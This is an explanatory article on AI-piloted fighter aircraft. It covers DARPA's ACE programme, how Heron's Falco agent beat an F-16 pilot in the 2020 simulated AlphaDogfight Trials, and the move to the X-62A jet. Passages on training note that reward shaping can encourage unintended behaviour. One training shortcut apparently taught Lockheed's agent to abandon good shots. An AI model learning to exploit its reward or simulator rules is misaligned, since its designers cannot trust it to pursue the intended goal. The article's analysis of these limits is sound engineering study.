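# Flight Simulation and Human Presence in AI-Piloted Combat Aircraft

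## What is an AI-piloted combat aircraft, and who may be aboard?

An AI-piloted combat aircraft is a military aircraft in which software, rather than a person, chooses the manoeuvres in a fight. The software, or AI agent, is usually a neural network trained to fly in a simulator. The aircraft may be a converted fighter with a pilot still aboard or a purpose-built jet with no cockpit. Most of the AI-piloted fighter flights in the news since 2020 had a pilot aboard, although the United States wants the technology mainly for aircraft with no one aboard.

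Much of the public record comes from one American programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, launched ACE in 2019. The programme used dogfighting to develop combat AI and to measure how far pilots trust it. ACE's agents flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. The US Air Force Test Pilot School, which trains test pilots and flight-test engineers at Edwards Air Force Base in California, operates the aircraft.

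### Ordinary automation and trained agents

Fighters have long been able to fly themselves in limited ways. An ordinary autopilot holds the heading, altitude and speed that a pilot sets. The automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and, when it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up, as Singletary, Cohen and colleagues explain in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). Pilots need this help because hard turns can make them disoriented or unconscious. Engineers decided in advance how Auto GCAS should respond. It contains no neural network or machine learning, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023).

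Programmers can write a whole dogfight the same way. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes scripts that programmers build from expert knowledge, with rules like "IF enemy in pursuit AND close, perform jink". One of its examples is a behaviour tree, a branching plan that the program runs through again from the top at every time step. This tree brings one aircraft up behind another by matching the target's speed and altitude while working through a series of steering goals. Scripted software is predictable, sometimes too predictable for training. Pilots learn to anticipate scripted enemies in simulators, so instructors end up controlling many of the enemies' actions by hand. But predictability aside, people can trace a scripted aircraft's actions, such as a left turn, to the lines of the script that caused them.

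Nobody writes that line for a trained agent. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the agent receives a description of the situation, issues a command, and gets back a number, the reward, that scores the result. It repeats this many times, and training adjusts the network so that its choices collect more reward over the whole fight. Training tries to maximise roughly r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, normally a little under one, makes later rewards count for less. An untrained agent wins too rarely to learn from winning alone, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. The result is a large set of numerical weights in which, as Gorton and colleagues put it, the rationale for any action is only implicit. People find out what such an agent does mainly by running it, which is why simulators and test flights matter so much.

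An aircraft often uses both sorts of software. In *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), an open-source training environment, the learned part chooses the heading, altitude, speed and when to release a weapon, while conventional controllers underneath it do the detailed flying.

### Near and far

A dogfight is air combat within visual range, in which each aircraft manoeuvres for a shot with its gun or a short-range missile. In beyond-visual-range combat, the two sides use sensors and long-range missiles to fight before the pilots can see each other. Sun and Tan give three reasons why long-range combat is hard for a learning agent: the agent has only partial information, its decisions may not show good or bad results until much later, and it carries few weapons. A one-on-one dogfight is a more compact problem, mostly about where the two aircraft are and how much speed and height each can still use.

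DARPA began with the dogfight partly because new fighter pilots do, and when it announced the programme it called dogfighting a crucible for both performance and trust (DARPA, 2019). The programme page, DARPA's *ACE*, says pilots must be able to trust the software at close range before the programme moves on to longer ranges. In practice the order was looser. In December 2022, agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory flew one-on-one engagements beyond visual range against a simulated adversary, on the same aircraft and in the same fortnight as ACE's dogfights. Still, by September 2026 Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights as routine for AI and long-range combat as the next step. The harder goal now is long-range combat with several aircraft on each side.

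### Three things that go by the name of simulation

An agent learns in a ground simulator, where no aircraft flies and a computer calculates how one would respond to each command. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built such a simulator for the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, a DARPA contest that prepared for ACE. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the laboratory's own account, reports that agents trained there against adversary agents the laboratory had written, then fought one another, and that the winner fought a human pilot.

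An in-flight simulator is a real aircraft that imitates a different one. A pilot in the X-62A moves a second control stick, and the aircraft's computers make the jet respond as the imitated aircraft would. The school first used this for teaching. By 2021 almost a thousand students and staff had used the jet to practise testing aircraft with "dangerously poor flying qualities", its chief test pilot told Casem (2021), in *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A*. The simulator is also useful for AI work because the X-62A can handle like an uncrewed aircraft, such as the MQ-20, a jet-powered drone, with a person aboard to take over if something goes wrong.

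Another kind of test is a real flight against simulated opponents. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 such flights in December 2022. The jet had to stay within real airspace boundaries, but its opponents, and any shots at them, were computer-generated. Engineers could swap one team's agent for another's in minutes. Such flights mainly test the simulation-to-flight gap, the difference between how an agent performs in a simulator and how it performs in the air. An official from the research laboratory's team said it was critical to fly the agents because of this gap.

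A single test can mix real and simulated parts. In the 2022 flights, the X-62A imitated an ordinary F-16 and fought a simulated enemy, using agents that had trained on the ground. In 2023, a real F-16 with a human pilot replaced the simulated opponent. In April 2026, an agent in the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to steer against a T-38 jet, making 27 intercepts in eight flights, as Ryan reported in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026). According to Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information. So "AI wins dogfight" can describe different events, depending on whether the aircraft, the opponent, the sensor data and the weapons were real.

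### What the people do

The person most often aboard is the safety pilot, who monitors the agent and can disengage it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a planned flight test, calls this pilot "the last line of safety". In that plan, a human flies the aircraft into and out of the test range. In between, the safety pilot monitors the aircraft's behaviour, is ready to take control at any time, and does so if other traffic comes close. VENOM, the US programme that turns ordinary F-16s into AI test aircraft, has a similar arrangement. A switch moves the jet between human and AI control, according to DARPA (2026), and the pilots also check that each flight meets its test objectives, as Stassis reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (2026). A safety pilot can stop the agent at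 once, but the switch does not alter the network, so the pilot cannot use it to change the agent's tactics in mid-fight.

A test subject is aboard so that researchers can study them. ACE aimed to measure and predict trust as well as build it, and the contractor SoarTech took on part of that work with the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. The experimenters decide what the displays show and which tasks and controls the subject has. If the design lets the subject take over from the agent, the experimenters also measure when that happens.

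A passenger has no duties aboard the aircraft, but can see and feel what it does and can presumably ask for it to stop. The famous example is Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who rode in an AI-controlled F-16 at more than 550 miles an hour as it chased a crewed jet (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024). A safety pilot is trained to stop the aircraft's maneuvers and is responsible for doing so. The X-62A carries one even when an AI agent or a controller on the ground is flying, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*.

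The commander of other aircraft sits in one cockpit and gives orders to uncrewed jets. Breaking Defense (2025) described a test in which the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat fighter, controlled an MQ-20 drone from a tablet. In a later exercise, the F-22 pilot could send the drone to new waypoints, have it patrol an area, or direct it to engage an airborne threat, according to GA-ASI (2026), the General Atomics company that builds the drone. The drone used its own sensors and flew itself. This commander assigns the drone's tasks while also flying the F-22, and sees what the data link and the fighter's own sensors provide. To stop the drone, the commander has to send another order, and that order has to reach the drone.

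DARPA envisioned a slightly different role for the commander in ACE. The agent would also fly the commander's own aircraft, leaving the person aboard free to act as a "battle manager" (DARPA, 2020). The commander would have to trust the software a great deal, since it would be maneuvering the aircraft hard while they watched the wider battle.

A remote supervisor oversees the aircraft from the ground. GA-ASI reported that for one flight of the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet meant to fight alongside crewed fighters, the autonomy was activated from a ground console and an operator then sent it commands. The operator of the rival YFQ-44A launched it with a button press, according to Janes. The aircraft then followed its mission plan, managed its own throttle, and could return to land at another button press. Its makers did not design it for remote piloting, so its supervisor can monitor it and call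 it home but cannot take over the flying as a safety pilot can.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and companies describe these arrangements with a shorthand about a "loop", meaning the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out how the terms map onto the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. A guided missile that homes by itself on an aircraft the pilot picked out still counts.
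- With a human *on* the loop, the system can select and engage targets, while an operator monitors it and can halt the engagement.
- With the human *out of* the loop, the system, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

These definitions all concern targets rather than who is flying, which makes some of the language around test flights confusing. DARPA calls its VENOM flights "human-on-the-loop" testing, by which it means that a pilot can take back the flight controls. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the phrase would mean that a person can halt an attack. A person's role in flying an aircraft could easily differ from their role in firing its weapons. In ACE's plan, for example, the person might choose the targets and the weapon while the agent handled the manoeuvring.

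*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, uses Altius drones to show that one machine can fit two categories, depending on how its users choose to run it. The defence company Anduril has marketed the drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage.

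Whether someone is aboard depends on where their body is, while control depends on what their commands can do. Singletary and colleagues showed this difference clearly in tests with a human pilot rather than an AI. Their software in the X-62A mixes the pilot's command with a safe backup manoeuvre in a proportion λ. At λ = 0 the aircraft follows the pilot's command unchanged, and at λ = 1 it follows only the backup manoeuvre. λ rises as the aircraft nears a limit on altitude, g-force or position. Over five flights and fourteen test scenarios, the aircraft stayed within its limits even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The pilot was aboard with working controls, but the software overrode the pilot's commands near the limits. By contrast, the YFQ-44A's operator was far from the aircraft but could still order it to land.

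### A short timeline

- **August 2020:** An AI agent beats a human fighter pilot in a simulator, in the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials.
- **December 2022:** AI agents fly the X-62A for the first time, against simulated opponents.
- **September 2023:** An agent flies the X-62A in a mock battle against a jet with a human pilot, by the date in Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation*. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) makes the 2023 tests public the following April.
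- **May 2024:** Frank Kendall rides in the X-62A while AI agents fly it.
- **February 2026:** GA-ASI announces that an F-22 pilot has directed an uncrewed MQ-20 in a live exercise.
- **July 2026:** DARPA announces that an AI agent has flown a VENOM F-16, with a pilot in the cockpit to monitor it.

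## How did an AI beat a fighter pilot in the 2020 simulator trials?

On 20 August 2020, an AI agent from Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won all five of its simulated dogfights against a US Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. It won mostly by aiming well. As the two aircraft rushed towards each other for their first pass, or merge, the agent kept its nose on Banger's aircraft more precisely than Banger could manage in return, and the simulator counted this as gunfire. The set-up suited this tactic because the agent received the exact positions of both aircraft and was not penalised for near-collisions. Agents have since dogfought in a real fighter, as Fortune (2024) reported, but the 2020 contest is still useful for understanding how this kind of training works because engineers on two of the teams involved published detailed accounts of their methods.

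### The simulated fight

Johns Hopkins APL built its simulator around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates the forces on an aircraft and its resulting motion. The agent had to fly the simulated aircraft itself. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, by Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), describes the set-up from the point of view of Lockheed Martin's team. They point out that most earlier research had either used much cruder simulations or let the agent pick from ready-made manoeuvres, such as a climb or a turn.

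At each step, the simulator gave the agent a list of numbers. These included the position, velocity and orientation of both aircraft, the acceleration, fuel and thrust of the agent's own aircraft, and the opponent's rotation rate and remaining "health". The numbers had no sensor noise. The agent then returned four numbers to set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle, which a pilot controls with the stick, pedals and throttle lever. JSBSim used these to calculate the aircraft's new position and motion. The simulator could run 50 of these steps per simulated second.

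Neither aircraft fired bullets. Each had an invisible cone sticking out of its nose, reaching from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead and one degree to either side. While an opponent was inside the cone, it lost health at a rate of

D = (3000 − d) / 2500 per second,

where d is the distance between the aircraft in feet. At 2,750 feet the rate is 0.1, and at 500 feet it is 1, so a close shot did ten times the damage of a distant one. The cone was also very narrow. One degree comes to about 52 feet at the far end and only 17 feet at a range of 1,000 feet.

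An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood in for the ground. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. Pope and colleagues do not list collision as a way to lose.

### Teaching an agent to fight

The simulator itself rewarded agents for the damage they did. A new agent earns almost no reward this way, because it rarely points within one degree of an opponent at the right distance. The developers mainly used two methods to address this problem.

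Reward shaping is the name for adding smaller rewards along the way. One of the terms that Lockheed used for this was

r = −(θ / 180)^(4/9),

where θ is the angle in degrees between the agent's nose and the opponent. The penalty is 1 when the opponent is directly behind and 0 when it is dead ahead, so every turn in the right direction earns something. The exponent matters too. Turning from 180 degrees to 171 improves the reward by about 0.02, while turning from 10 degrees to 1 improves it by about 0.18. Both are turns of nine degrees, but the formula pays about eight times as much for the one that finishes the aim. Lockheed added a bonus for holding the opponent in the cone, a penalty for being in the opponent's cone, and a penalty for flying low that began to bite at around 1,300 feet, a little above the hard deck.

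The APL engineers warned in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, however, that reward shaping often encourages unintended behaviour. It can also keep an agent from finding the best solution, because the developer has already written part of the solution into the reward. For their own strongest agent, they preferred curriculum learning, in which the agent starts with an easier task and moves on to harder ones. Each time the agent won often enough, the software moved the task one step closer to the full dogfight.

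An agent also needs varied opponents, because against a fixed one it soon learns to beat that opponent and little else. APL therefore used self-play, in which the newest agent fought frozen copies of its earlier versions. Once it won a high enough share of these fights, the software added a frozen copy of it to the pool and continued training. The agent faced skilled opponents more often than weak ones, but the weak ones stayed in the pool because a mixture makes it harder for an agent to rely on a single tactic.

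Lockheed combined the two ideas. Its agent started against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, it met harder ones, including earlier versions of itself and agents the engineers had built to mimic rival teams. The engineers used 30 different opponents besides self-play. After every fight, they adjusted the odds of facing each opponent so that the agent spent more time on the ones it struggled against.

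To keep track of who was better than whom, APL used Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. In the usual version, an agent with rating A has an expected score against an agent with rating B of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Suppose the newest agent has a rating of 1,400 and a frozen copy has 1,200. Then (B − A)/400 is −0.5, 10 to the power of −0.5 is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. A 200-point lead therefore means an expected score of about 76%. If the new agent does better than that over many fights, its rating goes up, and if it does worse, its rating goes down. APL's account describes the system in terms of a bell curve around each agent's skill, and Elo's original bell-curve version also gives 76% for this example.

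These ratings only compare agents within the pool, so a rating of 1,400 among copies of one agent can't be used to predict how that agent would do against a person who has never fought any of them. A single rating also can't show when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Lockheed's engineers ran into a mild form of this problem, as their best network varied with the opponent and where the aircraft started.

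### Lockheed Martin's agent

Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, had three separately trained networks, or policies, each of which could fly a whole dogfight in its own style. A fourth network, the selector, chose among them.

The control-zone policy tried to reach the area behind the opponent that fighter pilots call the control zone, where the opponent cannot shake off the attacker. The other two policies, both called shooters, had a reward that did not depend on being behind the opponent, so they learned to attack from any side, including head-on. The aggressive shooter went for close shots that did the most damage, even if this left it open to a counter-attack. The conservative shooter put more weight on staying in a position to score, even at long range, and on keeping out of the opponent's cone at any distance.

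Each policy took up to a month to train. The engineers then froze all three and spent up to a week training the selector. Ten times a second, the selector received the state of the fight and chose which policy controlled the aircraft. Its reward was close to the simulator's damage score, so it learned to choose whichever policy won.

All four networks learned with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that gives the agent extra reward for varying its behaviour. The agent maximises the total of r + αH, where r is the ordinary reward, H measures how spread out the agent's choices are, and α sets the weight given to H. This makes the agent try alternatives for longer before it settles on one way of acting.

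The selector seems to have done better than either of the two shooter policies could alone. In Lockheed's own tests, the version it entered in the final won 191 of 300 fights, lost 57 and drew the rest. These included 100 fights against each shooter policy flying alone, and it beat them 65–16 and 62–26.

Pope and colleagues also report that when they moved the agent to a different model of graphics processor, the same network with the same inputs gave commands that differed by about one part in a million. At 50 commands per second, these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss, which showed that the agent would need care in a real aircraft. The engineers fixed the problem by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two.

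The other problem may have come from a training shortcut. Training fights often ended almost as soon as one aircraft got a shot, which left little time to practice shooting. The engineers gave both aircraft ten times the normal health to make the exchanges last longer. They suspect that this taught the agent to give up a good shot for a better position next time. In the final against Heron, it seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet to set up for another exchange, though there usually wasn't one.

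### Heron Systems' agent

Heron's staff described their agent, Falco, mainly in interviews, so less is known about its reward and its network. Brett Darcey, then a vice president of the company, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that Heron began with soft actor-critic, the method Lockheed used, but its results stopped improving. After many experiments, the team decided that the method was holding them back. They switched to proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much any one round of training can change the agent, and started training again. Lockheed came second using soft actor-critic, so the choice of algorithm can't fully explain Heron's win.

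The reward was simple. According to Darcey, it was based on the angle and distance to the target, plus a few quantities derived from them. Most of the variety came from the opponents. Heron trained Falco in a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft, its lead developer, Ben Bell, said in *DARPA*, Aviation Week's article about the final. Darcey compared the league to the one used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II.

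Nobody at Heron told Falco to attack head-on. According to Darcey, the agents in the league became so good at ordinary dogfighting that they could rarely get behind each other, and many fights ended in draws. Some agents then found they could win by shooting during the first pass. These agents won more often, and Heron selected the winners. This account is plausible, but the tactic depended closely on the simulator's rules, since agents that could crash into each other or needed time to line up a real gun would have had a harder time discovering it.

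Heron also cared a lot about smooth flying. Falco changed its commands about 10 times a second, while many rivals seem to have done so 50 times. Bell said the slower rate forced the agent to plan its path for the next three seconds or so to keep an opponent in the cone. He thought this was why it beat Lockheed. By his account, the two aircraft would point at each other and both do damage, but Lockheed's nose would wander out of the cone for fractions of a second, during which only Falco scored. In its own analysis, Lockheed put more weight on distance. Its agent landed 7% more shots than Falco in their match, but from farther away, where each did less damage. The two explanations are compatible, and both involve small advantages in the same head-on exchange.

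It is unclear exactly how much Falco trained. Darcey said it had 31 years of flight time. His interviewer recalled four billion steps, which would make 12.7 years if each step was a tenth of a second, as Darcey thought. Aviation Week reported "at least" four billion steps, so 31 years could still be right. The article also mentions billions of dogfights, but that can't be right, because 31 years is a little under a billion seconds and each dogfight would have lasted less than a second. The true number was probably in the millions. By either estimate of flight time, Falco had far more practice than Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16.

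### From crashing to winning in nine months

DARPA picked eight teams for the trials: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The first event took place at APL in November 2019, according to APL, although DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) puts it in October. The agents fought opponents that APL had written, ranging from one that flew straight and level to one that had learned by self-play. Many of the teams' agents could barely fly, but by the second event, in January 2020, Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, thought their flying looked a lot like that of fighter pilots.

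The pandemic then delayed the final from April to August, with an extra practice tournament in May. Darcey thought the delay both hurt and helped Heron. The other teams caught up with its clear spring lead, but Heron also had time to improve Falco and pulled ahead again near the end.

DARPA had planned to hold the final event in Las Vegas, but APL hosted it online from 18 to 20 August. APL ran it like an esports tournament, with commentators, team videos and a YouTube live stream that had drawn more than 440,000 views by the time APL's engineers wrote their account. The teams fought five of APL's agents on the first day (Host, 2020) and each other on the second. The best four went through to a knockout on the third day, with 20 fights in each match. Lockheed beat PhysicsAI 13–2, Heron beat Aurora 17–2, and Heron beat Lockheed 16–4 in the final match.

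Falco then fought Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course, its school for elite instructors. Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. All five fights began from neutral positions, with neither side behind the other, at different altitudes. Falco won the first four quickly. Between rounds, Banger told an interviewer that "standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working" (Pressman, 2020, *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight*). When he tried to dodge the head-on attack, Falco got behind him.

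In the fifth fight, Banger changed his approach. He turned hard away from Falco's line of attack and took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was a sensible tactic, since Heron's agents had hit the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials, but Heron had spent the time before the final fixing that problem. Banger lasted longer than before but still lost. A Navy F/A-18 squadron commander who analysed the match for The War Zone counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco over the five fights and none by Banger.

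### What each side knew

APL tried to give both sides the same information. Banger's headset showed his speed, altitude and g-force, along with the opponent's distance, relative altitude, closing speed and angle. An icon pointed to the opponent when it was out of view, and the display flashed red when the opponent was hitting him. A pilot in a real dogfight would not see some of this.

Unlike Falco, though, Banger had to look at all this and make sense of it. In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, says the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the other pilot is doing. Pilots watch for tiny changes in the opponent's bank, because these reveal the next move. The simulator gave the agents the opponent's bank angle and roll rate as exact numbers. So the two sides may have had much the same information,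 but the agent didn't have to do the part Lee considers hardest to get it.

This mattered especially for the way Falco won. At a range of 1,000 feet, a sideways error of 20 feet in the opponent's position would be enough to make the cone miss the centre of the opponent's aircraft. Both aircraft were flying at more than 500 miles an hour, so in a head-on pass they closed at around 1,000 miles an hour. An agent using a real radar or camera would have had to aim with late and imperfect data, and the trials didn't test whether Falco could.

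Bell himself said that the set-up put the pilot at a disadvantage, because a virtual reality headset is a poor substitute for looking around in a real sky. But sitting in a chair also helped Banger, because he felt no g-forces. In the last fight both aircraft turned at 9 g for a long time, which would press a pilot into the seat with nine times their normal weight. The Navy commander recalled doing 9 g for about 30 seconds in a training centrifuge and then going home for a nap. In a real jet, Banger would probably have had to ease off sooner, but the agent would not.

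### What counted as a gun

The only weapon was the cone, and there were no missiles. *The Future of Air Warfare*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank, argues that long-range sensors and missiles are making one-on-one gun fights increasingly obsolete. The Navy commander called that argument tired, since pilots still end up close to the enemy for various reasons and still train for it. Dogfighting can be a good exercise for a learning agent whether or not it features in future air wars, but it can't show that the agent would win one.

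The cone also made shooting much easier than it is with a real gun. According to the Navy commander, a pilot has to line up with the opponent's plane of motion, judge the range and work out how far ahead to aim, all at once. Pilots aim ahead because bullets take time to arrive, but in the simulator the agent only had to point at the target's current position. It also had no trigger to pull, which Bell admitted spared Heron from teaching Falco when to fire. That would have been hard because there is so little data on it.

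The simulator made aiming a simpler problem, but Falco was extremely good at solving it. Banger had the same cone and couldn't use it nearly as well, and neither could Lockheed's agent, which had exactly the same data as Falco.

### Head-on attacks and the training rules

The winning tactic would have broken the U.S. Air Force training rules in force at the time. *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) sets a normal minimum distance of 500 feet between aircraft in practice dogfights. It also requires attackers within 9,000 feet to stop any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect, which is the attacker's position measured from the target's tail (0 degrees) to its nose (180 degrees). This bans gun attacks from within 45 degrees of the target's nose at that range. The simulator's cone reached only 3,000 feet, so the rules forbid every head-on shot that scored in the trials.

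Falco also broke the distance rule, sometimes coming within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft, including Banger's, were violating the limits "routinely". The simulator's hard deck was at 1,000 feet, while the rules require at least 5,000 feet for dogfights with no limits on manoeuvring.

These are peacetime rules, and an enemy wouldn't follow them. Banger pointed out that the rules also shape pilots' habits. He was not used to flying straight at another aircraft or taking that kind of shot, and he thought the agent could exploit this. If so, Falco won partly because of how Banger had been trained. A pilot with a few weeks' practice at head-on attacks in the simulator might have done better.

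Pilots also have practical reasons to avoid the tactic in war. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The Navy commander considered the head-on gun attack a low-probability shot for a human, with about three seconds to aim, fire and get out of the way. Bell told Sandboxx News that Falco would take the shot "if the agent sees a 51% chance of scoring a kill". That could be a reasonable gamble for a cheap aircraft with nobody in it, but it's a terrible one for a pilot. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to value its own safety more, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him in combat.

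### How much five wins can show

If the five fights were independent and Falco had the same chance p of winning each, its chance of winning all five was p⁵, which is 5% when p is about 0.55. A true win rate below about 55% would therefore have produced five wins less than one time in twenty, so the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the win rate is about 55%. The more usual two-sided 95% interval starts at about 48%, so it doesn't rule out an evenly matched pair.

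The five fights weren't independent, because the same pilot, in the same headset, fought the same agent each time. DARPA did not allow the agents to learn during the event, but Banger learned as he went. He had already watched Falco's earlier matches, and after the first four fights went badly, he came up with a new plan for the last one.

Banger flew all five fights, and what he learned along the way should have made each one harder for Falco, which makes the clean sweep more impressive. But any problem with his situation also affected all five fights. If the headset bothered him, or if years of training rules had left him with one bad habit, Falco could have won five times for the same reason. The match is decent evidence that Falco was better than Banger under those conditions, but it is weaker evidence about F-16 pilots in general because it tested only one.

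Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. Pope and colleagues don't identify the pilot, so he may be the same person who lost to the other agent. Lockheed's agent also took head-on shots and exploited the pilot's mistakes when he gave up a good position.

In a rematch in early 2021, Sungho, who had won a tournament in the flight simulation game *Digital Combat Simulator*, fought Falco five times. He lost the first several fights but shot it down once, according to Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021). Heron congratulated him and attributed his win to human adaptability and real-time learning, which its AI did not yet have. One loss in five would lower the 55% bound to about 34%, which mainly shows how little five fights can establish. Sungho's win also suggests that a person with enough attempts could find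 ways to beat an agent that no longer learns. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* reported on the day of the final that DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada so that other Air Force pilots could try. A few dozen pilots with a few dozen attempts each would have been a much better test than the one on YouTube.

### What the organisers claimed

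The organisers were fairly open about the trials' limits. Javorsek said the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers", and that pilots never trust anything from simulation alone. Justin Mock, who commentated on the final for DARPA, said the trials were in no way definitive, but showed AI that works "in this limited area, in this specific scenario". APL's engineers noted that some unrealistic conditions, such as perfect information, had helped the agents beat expert pilots.

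They also told critics that the trials were meant to show that an agent could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard moves of a dogfight, and to earn some respect from pilots by doing so, rather than to beat a pilot. Darcey accepted that Falco had a great advantage over Banger. "But that wasn't the point", he said; the trials were meant to show that people should take the technology seriously.

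DARPA's reply was consistent with what it had said before the final. In its 2019 announcement, it said it wanted the contestants to help lay the foundations of AI dogfighting for the rest of the ACE programme. Shortly before the final, it told The Daily Beast that the trials could succeed whether the human or the machine won. By these standards the trials did succeed, because agents that could hardly stay in the air in November were dogfighting competently by August, and two very different designs reached that level.

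Falco won most of its fights with a head-on shot, which is not a basic fighter manoeuvre and which pilots are not allowed to practise. The fights where that shot wasn't available are better evidence than the 5–0 score that the agents could dogfight in a way a flying instructor would recognise. When Banger or Lockheed's agent declined the head-on pass, Darcey said, Falco could turn with them, get behind and shoot from there. Lockheed's agent had also learned to hold a position behind its opponent, and usually gained the advantage over Falco when it survived the first exchange.

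Some officials overstated the results. David Honey, then DARPA's acting deputy director, opened the final by saying that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Nothing in the trials supported that. Falco had never dealt with a faulty sensor, a second enemy or a real gun, and it could not take input from a person. Darcey said a few weeks later that Falco would fly as if a human wingman would make the same head-on attacks it did, and would perform poorly when the wingman didn't. Heron's next step was to put the agent in a drone with a wingspan of two or three feet, cheap enough for the team to risk crashing.

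## What changed when the AI moved from the simulator to a real fighter?

ACE's agents could fly a real F-16 from their first week of flights, in December 2022. Fighting close to another aircraft was harder, because training in the simulator had not discouraged some habits that worried the pilots, such as closing too fast for a gunshot. The agents still didn't have to find their opponent, one of their biggest advantages in the simulator, because they received its position and movements as data. No agent in the X-62A steered towards a live target using a sensor on its own jet until April 2026.

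According to *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DARPA had planned to move the agents from the simulator to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. ACE skipped the drones. Its programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved a year or more. Skipping them was reasonable because the X-62A had a pilot aboard and a set of computers between the experimental software and the jet's own controls.

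### From the agent to the control surfaces

In the 2020 trials, the agent's four numbers went straight into a program that calculated the aircraft's motion. According to Gregory Search's *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ACE's agents still commanded the stick, rudder and throttle. But on the X-62A, these commands pass through several layers of software before any part of the aircraft moves.

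The agent connects to the jet through the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM), a framework that Johns Hopkins APL built. ACE's technical lead at APL said the AI agents can't fly the X-62A without it. Several organisations wrote agents for ACE, and ADOM lets the test team fit any of them to the same aircraft. APL also developed the simulated weapons, a software version of the training rules, and the communication links that let the pilots and the ground team follow the test.

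The next component is the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), a Lockheed Martin computer system that accepts commands from an agent aboard or an operator on the ground. SACS steers a simulated aircraft rather than the F-16 itself. The mathematical model of that simulated aircraft is in the VISTA Simulation System (VSS), supplied by the contractor Calspan.

The VSS then has to make the real jet move like the model. It does this with a model-following algorithm from Lockheed, which helps turn stick and throttle commands for the imitated aircraft into inputs for the X-62A's own flight controls, as Aviation Week's *X-Plane Advances New Uncrewed Combat Aircraft Design* explains. In the textbook version of model following, the computer keeps the error

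e = y_model − y_jet

as close to zero as it can, where y_model is how the imitated aircraft would be moving and y_jet is how the real one is moving. Suppose the agent commands a right roll and the model responds at 90 degrees per second. If the jet is only managing 80, the error is 10, and the computer asks for more roll until the two match.

The AI's commands go through the F-16's flight control computer, which makes the final calculation of how far each control surface moves. The aircraft needs constant correction from this computer because its designers gave up some natural stability to make it more manoeuvrable. A human pilot in an ordinary F-16 flies through the same computer. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes a video in which Que Harris, Lockheed's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, said the agents send commands "as if they were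 sending commands into the simulated model of VISTA".

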